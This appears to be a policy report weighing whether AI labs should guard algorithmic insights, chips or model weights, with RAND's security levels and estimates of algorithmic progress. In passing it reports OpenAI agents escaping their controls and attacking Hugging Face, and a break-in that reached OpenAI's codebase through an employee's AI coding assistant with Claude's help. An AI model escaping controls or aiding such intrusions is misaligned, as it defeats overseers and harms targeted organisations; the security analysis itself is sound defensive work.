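Training insights have brought large, lasting gains. One came from the discovery that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. But a thief usually needs a big cluster to exploit training insights. Post-training insights take less compute to apply, so a small team could use one to improve an open-weight model. Inference insights include speculative decoding, which produces answers faster by having a small model draft text and a larger one check it.

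Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how hard an insight is to guard: its size, how many people need access to it, where it is recorded, and whether outsiders can observe it. Two more, transferability and shelf life, affect how much a rival would want it.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a useful test case. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and in the usual version the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

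P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred, and a two-point advantage raises an answer's chance to about 88 percent. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI reported in a 2022 paper on the method that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

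| Property | Why it matters | Learning from human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Size | People can memorize or pass on a short idea | A few sentences convey the idea, but a working system also needs code, instructions for raters and well-chosen settings |
| Access | Each person who needs it is a possible leak | Researchers, engineers and managers of raters each need part of it |
| Medium and location | A thief needs different methods for code, documents and conversation | It exists in all three |
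| Observability | Outsiders may infer it from the product | Users notice better answers but can't see the settings |
| Transferability | A method that works on many models is worth more | It works on most language models |
| Shelf life | Rediscovery or a better method ends the advantage | Researchers published the core method in 2017 |

RAND researchers think early access to this method would have brought a lasting advantage. But OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published its core idea in 2017, and no competitor released a comparably successful chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The idea was evidently much less valuable without the practical details and the knowledge that it was worth applying to large language models.

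The study found no strong relationship between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its most important secrets are the hardest to steal. The transformer is among the most valuable insights in the field, and workshop participants thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call. The weights of a leading model, by contrast, fill several terabytes, according to Toner.

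### How insights leak

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their findings on the judgment of 20 experts and a literature search. Before a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, the experts rated how feasible different attacks were for attackers of different strengths, and how well different defenses would work. Ten attended in person and the other ten contributed separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They then compared the ratings of attacks and defenses to find where their draft security levels were too weak or too strict.

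Most of the participants were security specialists. The study lists only one under AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge attacks than how much secrecy would slow research. The ratings are also opinions about what attackers could do, and nobody knows how many insights attackers have stolen.

The resulting catalog has 44 methods of attack in nine categories. Four categories involve breaking into computer systems: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls, and bypassing them. The other five are attacks specific to AI systems, recruiting or manipulating people, surveillance and other access to data or networks, physical intrusion, and attacks through suppliers.

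Of the 44 methods, 38 come from RAND's report on weights. The other six were added mainly because people can communicate an insight in ways they can't communicate a huge file of numbers. Eavesdropping on a conversation may be enough to steal an idea, but it is at most one step in stealing weights.

The experts worried most about people, including employees who let something slip at a conference or a party. They also thought even amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these exploit the defender's mistakes. Security staff at AI companies raised the newer concern that an internal AI assistant with access to the whole codebase may show employees material they have no permission to see.

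### Five levels of protection

RAND's central recommendation is to compartmentalize secrets, dividing them among separate groups so that one disloyal employee or break-in exposes only some of them. The compartments become stricter at each of the five security levels.

| Level | Attacker the defenses should stop | What the organization does | How staff share insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with several days and up to $1,000 | Requires multifactor logins, encrypts disks and monitors key devices | Any employee can open any team's research |
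| 2 | One skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Trains staff in security, manages their devices and has exit procedures for people who leave | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Screens new hires, watches for unusual behavior and bans personal devices for AI research | Formal compartments have codewords, access lists and their own nondisclosure agreements |
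| 4 | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a government's help | Cuts key networks off from the internet, restricts foreign travel and makes staff report relationships that could expose them to pressure | Each compartment has its own encryption keys, and the most sensitive material requires two people's approval |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years, up to $1 billion and a leading government's help | Uses isolated buildings and government-cleared staff, bans remote work on insights and may house staff on site | Staff in a top compartment work in no other, and couriers carry data between compartments |

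The study illustrates the drawback of compartments with an invented company. A researcher choosing training data needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the mix of data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the head of the other team sends a summary instead. At level 3, someone with clearance writes a version that leaves out the techniques, and the transfer triggers an alert because it is the first between those compartments.

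By level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe and has to send requests through an administrative office. Two people prepare the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a designated place. This procedure would hinder a spy, but it would also discourage the researcher from asking.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most leading developers may already have the measures for levels 1 and 2. The level 3 measures resemble those used by defense contractors. Levels 4 and 5 would probably need government support and years of preparation, which supports Aschenbrenner's view that companies should start early.

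These measures add to the protection of weights and don't replace it, since stolen weights can give away some of the methods behind them.

The study does not recommend which insights companies should protect, because the answer depends on how much harm an insight could enable, how likely others are to discover it, what competitors are doing, and whether faster AI progress is desirable at all. A technique that improves medical reasoning, for example, calls for different treatment from one that makes weapons easier to build. The study examines what a company would have to do if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given attacker. It is therefore good evidence that insights are hard to guard, but it does not establish that they should take priority over chips or weights. Toner, who also warns about stolen methods, says that people in the field generally give weights the highest priority.

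### Rediscovery

An insight that never leaks still loses its value when a rival has the same idea. Toner told the Senate that Chinese AI scientists are innovative and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal. Outsiders can also easily notice and reproduce some insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

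Aschenbrenner answered by comparing AI labs to quantitative trading firms. People at these firms told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough information to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet the firms keep their secrets and their profits. Their success shows that an organization can keep small, valuable ideas to itself. But unlike a trading firm, which doesn't sell its strategies, an AI company sells access to its model, and competitors can tell from the model's abilities which kinds of research are working.

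How much rediscovery matters depends on how quickly it happens. If methods improve by a factor g each year, and a rival obtains each insight t years after the leader does, the leader's advantage in methods is

advantage = g^t

With g = 3, this gives the following values.

| Time until the rival has the same insight | Advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
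| 9 months | 2.3 times |
| 1 year | 3 times |
| 2 years | 9 times |
| 4 years | 81 times |

Wang estimates that American labs are six to nine months ahead. If their insights also gave them an advantage for that long, those insights would be worth about as much as doubling their compute, which is less than the 3.5-fold compute gap that Parrack estimates between individual labs. For the insights to be worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute, the advantage would have to last a little over two years on average.

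However, the present lead is a poor guide to the value of well-kept secrets, because Aschenbrenner's complaint was that labs were guarding theirs badly. He was right that reinforcement learning would become central to AI development. He also predicted in 2024 that key breakthroughs would reach China within two years unless security improved. Chinese labs have stayed close, as he feared, but the size of the gap doesn't show whether they did so through theft, published research or their own discoveries.

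### Stolen methods without chips or know-how

A training recipe is useless to someone who can't train a model, so the case for guarding insights, at least those about training, is weak when the rivals are terrorist groups or small states. It is stronger when the rival is China, which has large data centers and skilled engineers.

A shortage of chips also doesn't necessarily reduce the time a rival saves by stealing a method. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of lead time, that a rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A method that triples its efficiency saves it ln(3)/ln(10) years, or almost six months, however many chips it has. The saving would be smaller for a rival with few chips if the method worked less well at small scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer.

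Missing know-how is a more serious obstacle. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Andrew Lohn of CSET cites the machines that print the most advanced chips. Stolen designs are not enough to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that engineers carry in their heads. If AI research is similar, a thief who copied the code would still struggle to use it.

But Lohn thinks this protection is weakening. Organizations are writing down more of what their employees know so that AI agents can use it, and a hacker can copy whatever is written down. An AI company that automates its own research is probably doing this faster than most. If so, a thief will be able to learn more from a company's files.

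Lohn also questions how badly China wants the most advanced methods. He thinks American companies are racing to build the most capable systems, while China mainly wants its models to be widely used, for which cheap, adequate models are enough. That would make China less interested in some frontier research, but methods that make models cheaper to run would suit its strategy well. Lohn adds that China's incentives to steal are growing because the best models now give an advantage in hacking and because outsiders can't test the ones that companies hold back.

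### Whether secrecy slows research too much

Companies could limit leaks by telling fewer people. Aschenbrenner estimated that thousands of people across the leading labs could see the most important secrets, although only dozens at any one lab needed the details of a given breakthrough. He thought a company could vet and monitor those few closely. RAND analysts are less optimistic, because engineers and other staff often need to understand a technique to apply it, and many researchers need access to training insights in particular.

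Aschenbrenner accepted that tighter security would slow research, but he thought it better to keep an advantage that grows at 90 percent of the present speed than to have rivals steal all of it. He added that a company that accepted a 10 percent slowdown on its own might fall behind its American competitors, even though the country would be better off if every company accepted it.

His comparison favors secrecy because it sets complete protection against complete loss. Intermediate cases are less clear. Suppose again that the leader's methods improve threefold a year and that the rival's own research improves its methods 1.5-fold. Let v be the leader's speed as a share of its speed without security, and let L be the share of the difference in growth that leaks to the rival. The gap in methods then grows each year by a factor of

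growth in the gap = (3^v / 1.5)^(1 − L)

| Policy | Leader's speed (v) | Leakage (L) | Yearly growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security, and everything leaks | 100% | 100% | 1.00 times |
| Perfect security, small slowdown | 90% | 0% | 1.79 times |
| Loose security | 100% | 50% | 1.41 times |
| Tighter security, small slowdown | 90% | 25% | 1.55 times |
| Tighter security, large slowdown | 70% | 25% | 1.31 times |

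In this example, cutting leakage from 50 to 25 percent gives the leader a bigger advantage than loose security only if it slows the leader by less than about 21 percent. A slowdown also leaves the leader with worse models than it would otherwise have, which matters to a company that has to sell them.

These numbers are invented, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not estimate the leakage or the slowdown. Their experts disagreed most about this trade-off. Both those who wanted strong security and those who emphasized its drawbacks generally accepted that the threat was real and the drawbacks were significant, but they differed on whether the benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Most of the people from intelligence agencies considered physical measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms essential, while some cybersecurity experts thought them unnecessary or too expensive.

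The objection is strongest against levels 4 and 5. It is a weak reason to neglect levels 1 and 2, which cost little and would stop many of the easiest attacks.

### How well AI companies keep their secrets

Public records suggest that even basic protection has had gaps. According to Toner, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. Lohn told a congressional commission that a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 exposed a routine the company used to sabotage models built to copy its product.

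The clearest test came in July 2026, when three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI's systems and reported what they found (Jaiswal, Pedhapati and Maini, *Hacking OpenAI*, 2026). They combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's public forum with a fault in its login system to gain access to several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They then reached the company's internal codebase through one employee's AI coding assistant.

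They got from the first discovery to the codebase in less than 72 hours. To prove that they had access, they submitted a harmless change and then stopped. OpenAI fixed the fault about 14 hours after their first report and later paid them $6,500.

The Wall Street Journal's sources, quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), said the codebase contained "OpenAI's algorithmic secrets." According to 张's Chinese account of the Journal's report, *3个人+Claude，攻进OpenAI核心代码库！AI正在降低黑客门槛*, the codebase did not contain model weights. This fits RAND's view that a company can keep its weights in a few places but has to spread its insights among the people and tools that use them.

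The break-in shows that outsiders could reach the secrets, but not that anyone stole them. OpenAI's review found only "limited" reading of code changes and of information about the codebase. A thief would also have had to find the valuable ideas among a lot of ordinary software. Even so, the attack took three people a few days, and a foreign intelligence agency has far more people. Such a team is close to the attackers that RAND's level 2 should stop, although Hacktron had spent some months studying AI companies beforehand.

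The three also had help from AI, which RAND's scale doesn't take into account. Their first attempt on OpenAI's forum, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 while they were working, and Deutscher reports that the new model quickly found a way past the forum's defenses. RAND grades attackers by their numbers, time and money, using definitions from 2024. If AI lets three people do what once took ten, a company that meets one of RAND's levels may be less safe than the level implies.

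Four days before the break-in, the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on new threats to the United States. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, told members that China's main intelligence service would now be looking at frontier AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). H.R. McMaster, a former national security advisor, said American counterintelligence had fallen far behind and blamed the long focus on terrorism after the September 11 attacks.

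Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI after writing the CSET paper on the AI triad, also testified that private companies had become important targets. He still wanted chips protected, and he criticized the Trump administration for loosening export controls and asked for stricter action against smuggling.

The witnesses were former officials giving their assessments, and Defense One's account of the hearing mentions no newly discovered theft of an AI method. It does identify a policy gap, because the White House has told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but has not created a dedicated counterintelligence program like the one it ordered for quantum research.

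The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold wants the government to go much further. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025), he proposes that the state enforce secrecy for new algorithms behind models of intermediate risk and classify the methods behind high-risk models as state secrets. Broad measures also have risks, and at a hearing of the House committee on China in June 2026, some participants cautioned against sweeping anti-China measures, as Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*.

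### What the labs have changed

The most visible change is that AI companies publish less. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that the leading labs no longer published their advances, and The Information reported in June 2026 that frontier companies were releasing less research. Publishing less takes little effort compared with building compartments, and it removes rivals' easiest way to learn new methods. However, it does not prevent theft, and outside researchers also lose access to the results. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, has responded by encouraging academics to publish more open research.

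According to 张, OpenAI also moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work after the Hacktron break-in and an incident two weeks earlier in which its AI agents escaped their controls and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face.

Companies can keep their methods secret without preventing governments from learning about the risks of AI. Toner argues that the information the public most needs, such as the results of safety tests and the goals that companies train their models to pursue, overlaps very little with trade secrets. Her list also includes how far companies have automated their own research, which is harder to separate from trade secrets. The evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment concerned this automation.

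## How much of AI progress comes from compute and how much from algorithms

Whether it is more important to guard chips or algorithmic insights depends on why models improve. A rival that stole every method would still fall behind without chips if larger training runs explain almost all of the improvement, but it could keep up with far fewer chips than the leader if better methods explain almost all of it. Estimates of the share that comes from methods range from just over a tenth to about four-fifths.

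Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, by how much the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls over time.

### A regression on 809 models

The best evidence for compute comes from three researchers at MIT. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know whether leading developers owe their results to proprietary techniques (the "secret sauce") or to larger training runs. They measured performance by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

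ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The left side converts it to log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50 percent. On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 percent is larger than one from 50 to 55 percent. The constant β₀ sets the starting level, and c is training compute, calculated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data.

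| Term | What it captures | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| β × log₁₀(c) | Scale: the gain from more training compute | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, and the top model's compute grew almost 5,000-fold |
| δ | Shared progress: the gain over time at equal compute, whoever the developer is | 7.5-fold |
| ν | Secret sauce: a developer's lasting advantage at equal compute | Up to 61-fold, compared with a group of small developers |
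| ε | Everything else about a particular model | 41-fold between efficient and inefficient models from the same company |

The multiples in the last three rows come from converting each effect into the amount of extra compute that would have raised scores equally:

compute factor = 10^(effect / β)

At equal compute, the log-odds for models from the last nine months of the data were 0.692 higher than for those from the first year. Dividing 0.692 by 0.789, the unrounded value of β, gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is about 7.5. The 41-fold spread compares models at the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency.

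Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to see what drove progress at the frontier. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, or about 2.5 in log-odds. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. Model-specific factors subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its size, date and developer would predict. Scale accounted for 77 percent of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's, which they summarize as 80 to 90 percent.

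Methods mattered much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the minimum training compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold, with shared progress and proprietary techniques contributing about equally. When small developers are included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. That supports guarding chips, at least against a rival that wants the world's best model. A rival that would settle for last year's capability can reach it largely through better methods.

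The developer effects also give little support to the idea that secrets kept American labs ahead in those years. By the same conversion, the Chinese company 01.AI was about 23 times as efficient as the small developers, OpenAI about 10 times, Anthropic about 9 times and Alibaba's Qwen team about 7 times. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are so imprecise that neither differs significantly from the small developers.

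### What the regression can miss

The frontier comparison depends most on the figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, which is an outsider's estimate. For large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues had to rely on figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 operations. If the true number were ten times smaller, scale would have contributed 2.1 of the 2.5 points instead of 2.9, with β unchanged. When they repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, scale was still the main driver.

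The result is more sensitive to the assumption that compute helps large and small models equally. In an appendix, they fit the equation separately to the 61 larger models from major developers, and β falls from 0.79 to 0.47. With that value, the extra compute behind GPT-4.5 accounts for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, and shared progress is about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. Sixty-one models are too few for a precise estimate, but scale's share of the improvement could plausibly be nearer two-thirds than nine-tenths.

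The study also doesn't fully account for reinforcement learning. Its formula for c omits the computation that goes into it. The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while working through a problem. Adding them made frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were only a few months old.

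The study's definition of secret sauce includes distillation from larger teacher models, which biases the results in the other direction. A small model trained this way looks very efficient because its compute total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The regression therefore attributes some of the effect of that earlier compute to the company's technique.

### Kaplan's statement

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic took nearly the opposite position, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. As evidence, he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high.

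That is at most a fortieth of what Mertens and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. If their figure is right, methods improved greatly in little more than a year. If it is too high, as Kaplan says the estimates for Claude are, then scale contributed less to progress before 2025 than the regression implies.

The word "most" permits exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum discussion (backslashN, 2026), reports a later clarification that the 10^26 limit also covers reinforcement learning. But Vladimir Nesov replied there that the statement still allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Kaplan's figure is therefore better evidence about models near the frontier than about the best one.

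It still matters for export controls, because a training run of 10^26 operations is within China's reach. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 percent of its maximum, 25,000 of them would finish the run in about four months. Huawei's Horinger data center, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, could finish it in about five weeks if its chips ran equally well, though Huawei's software makes that doubtful. A Chinese lab with that much capacity would have enough chips for the final run but would lack the methods, or the compute for the experiments that produce them.

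Those experiments explain why Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may train its released models cheaply but still need huge clusters to work out how to do so.

### The 2026 loss curves

Companies have also begun to publish a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one-half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

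In November, Pachocki (2026) released OpenAI's record of its models' loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he acknowledged that it would show competitors where the company stood. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase that was not in their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

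Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively. Lorica attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

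Mowshowitz names one exception, GPT-4.5, which improved on its predecessors because it was larger. The regression's frontier comparison ends with that model. Because Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models, they ended up measuring OpenAI's progress by the release in which scale mattered most.

The steep fall in loss in 2026 is harder to attribute, since both more compute and better methods reduce loss. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once to much larger runs. If so, compute and algorithms both contributed to the acceleration. gw offers this only as the default explanation until a better one is found, but the bend in the curve does coincide with a model that OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as the product of two years' research.

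The measurements also have flaws. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons between models before and after the change, and it tested the models on a small sample. Falling loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indexes show no break in trend to match the one in loss. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how much models gain from producing longer answers.

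### Do the findings conflict?

The two accounts mostly describe different years and different kinds of training. The regression covers a period when developers were making pretraining runs much larger, and it leaves out the reasoning models that overtook the models in its data. Kaplan wrote after two years in which reinforcement learning had become central. But the accounts conflict over how much compute the large proprietary models used, and only the companies can settle that.

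Studies also draw the line between compute and algorithms in different places. Reinforcement learning is a method, but applying it takes compute, and reasoning models use more compute for every answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures around the time these models appeared. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute at inference all arrived within the same few months, so their effects can't be separated in the data.

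Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached an intermediate answer. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then related each model's capability to its training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The slope k measures how much compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe gives an estimate of k that doesn't mix in changes of method. The average k over three Llama families was 0.168.

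Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and b, the part attributed to better methods, rose by about 0.30. Better methods therefore account for a little over half of the improvement, and compute for the rest. But the three families gave quite different slopes, and across the full range of estimates, the share from methods could be from under a fifth to about nine-tenths. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on the same question, guesses 60 to 80 percent.

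Developers use compute to find better algorithms, so even a perfect measurement of these shares would understate the importance of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) includes this effect in its forecast of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In its model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. That link is an assumption, but it is consistent with the steady growth of compute and task length from 2019 to 2025. Defenders of export controls can also use it to respond to Kaplan.

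### How fast methods improve

Estimates of how fast AI methods improve range from about twofold to 60-fold a year. The last column below shows how long a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would take to match the leader's current model, if the rival's compute stayed fixed and its methods improved at the stated rate.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to close a tenfold gap |
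|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023, rebuilt from individual innovations | 2.1-fold | 37 months |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold | 25 months |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress in non-reasoning models, early 2023 to late 2024 | About 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Models at the capability frontier | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 15 months |
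| Ho and colleagues | The most efficient methods at each date | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 13 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Compute needed to reach existing capability levels, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 7 to 10 months |

The 3.5-fold figure comes from spreading the regression's 7.5-fold gain over the about 20 months between the midpoints of its first and last periods. It is a rough average, since the regression's estimate of shared progress is as high for mid-2024 as for early 2025.

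The threefold rate is the best known, and Aschenbrenner's estimate of half an order of magnitude a year is close to it. But the threefold rate describes pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models. The sixfold rate covers newer models and includes the effects of post-training, which is a good reason to expect it to be higher. Its range is so wide that it doesn't rule out the threefold rate.

The highest rates come from measuring catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* selects the models that reached or exceeded some capability level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them.

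A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, drive its estimate. Their developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to reach a new level of capability, when the best methods available would have needed only 20. If another developer reaches that level with 5 units a year later, the compute used has fallen 20-fold, but the best methods have improved only fourfold. The commenter expected that removing the two models would bring the estimate back into line with earlier work.

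The objection is a good reason not to treat 60-fold as the speed of research, but the number is still meaningful, because the commenter agreed that later developers match such models with far less compute. The study of 809 models gives a similar range. Over the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, it found a 50-fold fall among major developers, or about sixfold a year, and an 8,000-fold fall with small developers included, or about 60-fold a year.

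If a leader fears that a rival will soon have today's capabilities, the catch-up rate matters more, and it leaves the leader little time. That rate will probably be lower when the first developer to reach a given level was already efficient, because followers then have less waste to remove. If the leader fears being overtaken, the rate at the frontier matters more, and better methods there also help the leader.

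### Methods that pay off only at scale

All these rates treat a better method as saving the same proportion of compute for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption, and their comparison of transformers with the older LSTMs showed that it can be badly wrong. The reason lies in how error falls as compute grows. Above a floor that no amount of training removes, a model's loss follows a power law:

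loss above the floor = a × C^(−α)

A larger exponent α means that extra compute helps more. Let the old method have exponent α and the new one a larger exponent α′. The new method then matches the old one while using less compute by a factor of

gain = constant × C^(1 − α/α′)

If the exponents α and α′ are equal, the gain is the same at every level of compute. If α/α′ is 0.75, the gain grows with the fourth root of compute, so it is ten times as large for a developer with 10,000 times the compute.

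Most of the methods the researchers tested gave the same efficiency gain at every size, and together these improved efficiency less than tenfold. The gains varied with size for two changes, the move from LSTMs to transformers and the correction of a recipe from a 2020 paper with Kaplan as lead author. That recipe had led developers to make models too large for their training data. Measured in logarithms, these two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct at 2023 levels of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the error in the recipe went uncorrected until 2022 partly because it made little difference until training runs became very large.

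As a result, developers with large training runs have gained more from algorithmic progress than those with small ones. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a large run for 2023, methods had become about 3,360 times as efficient since 2012. At 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady doubling of chip performance, would have brought in ten years.

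The yearly rate of efficiency improvement also depends on which old method is the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, improve by about 63 percent a year when the baseline is an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary transformer, they are always about twice as efficient, so the measured rate is zero. A high rate may therefore reflect growing compute more than new ideas. The compute budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, and that growth alone would make an old method look better every year if its advantage increases with scale.

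These conclusions rest on projections from very small models, and the study covers nothing after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding about the past but suggests that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected ever larger clusters. If so, a country cut off from chips could direct its research toward methods that work well with few chips, which would reduce the disadvantage of working at small scale.

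### A stolen method in a smaller cluster

The two efficiency figures give a rough idea of what a thief with limited compute would gain. If someone still using the methods of 2012 had stolen all those of 2023, and if the gain rises evenly between the two measured points on a logarithmic scale, then the gain grows roughly as C^0.36, where C is the thief's compute.

| Thief's training compute | Gain in efficiency from the stolen methods |
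|---|---|
| 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the large 2023 run | 3,360-fold |
| 3.5 times less | About 2,100-fold |
| 10 times less | About 1,450-fold |
| 1,000 times less | About 270-fold |
| 10^16 operations, about a million times less | 20-fold |

A shortage of chips therefore protects a leader's methods very well against someone with a few machines, but only moderately against a large rival. Parrack estimates a 3.5-fold gap between leading American and Chinese labs, at which a thief would keep almost two-thirds of the gain. How much of the gain a thief loses on a single stolen method depends on the type of method. A better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, would probably save the same proportion of compute on a cluster of any size. Something like the transformer would lose a good part of its advantage on a smaller cluster.

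Scale dependence also makes some secrets more worth stealing. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method that transforms large training runs may look unremarkable or even harmful in small ones, so researchers who can't run large tests may discard it. A lab with few chips would struggle to discover such a method, but could still use much of it once someone else showed that it worked. China's data centers are large enough to benefit from such methods, which strengthens the case for keeping secret what American labs learn from their most expensive experiments.

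Secrecy would mostly delay followers rather than stop them. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) models how developers with small budgets approach the frontier, assuming that everyone benefits from better methods. It acknowledges that catching up could become much slower if leading companies kept their innovations to themselves, but in its model small developers still catch up in the long run as long as the field shares some progress.

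## The case for guarding closed model weights

A rival that steals a method still has to train a model with it. A rival that steals the weights of a finished model can skip that step, and this is the main reason some people would guard weights first. They make four claims:

1. The file holds the result of everything the developer spent on chips, data, research and staff.
2. A thief can use it almost at once.
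3. A thief can remove the safeguards that limit what the model will do for its users.
4. A company can defend one large file on known servers more easily than it can defend ideas or people.

The argument applies only to closed weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that nobody gains by securing copies of a model its developer has already published.

### One file, ready to use

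RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Reproducing either model would also have required the training data and methods. A thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the network layout the weights fit into, and chips to run it on. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file. RAND put the 2024 cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million dollars would buy about 150 billion words.

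A thief gains more than the price of the training run. By the earlier calculation, Huawei's Horinger data center could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about five weeks if its chips ran well. Stealing the resulting model would save a Chinese lab much more than five weeks, because the lab would also skip the experiments the leader needed to learn how to do the run.

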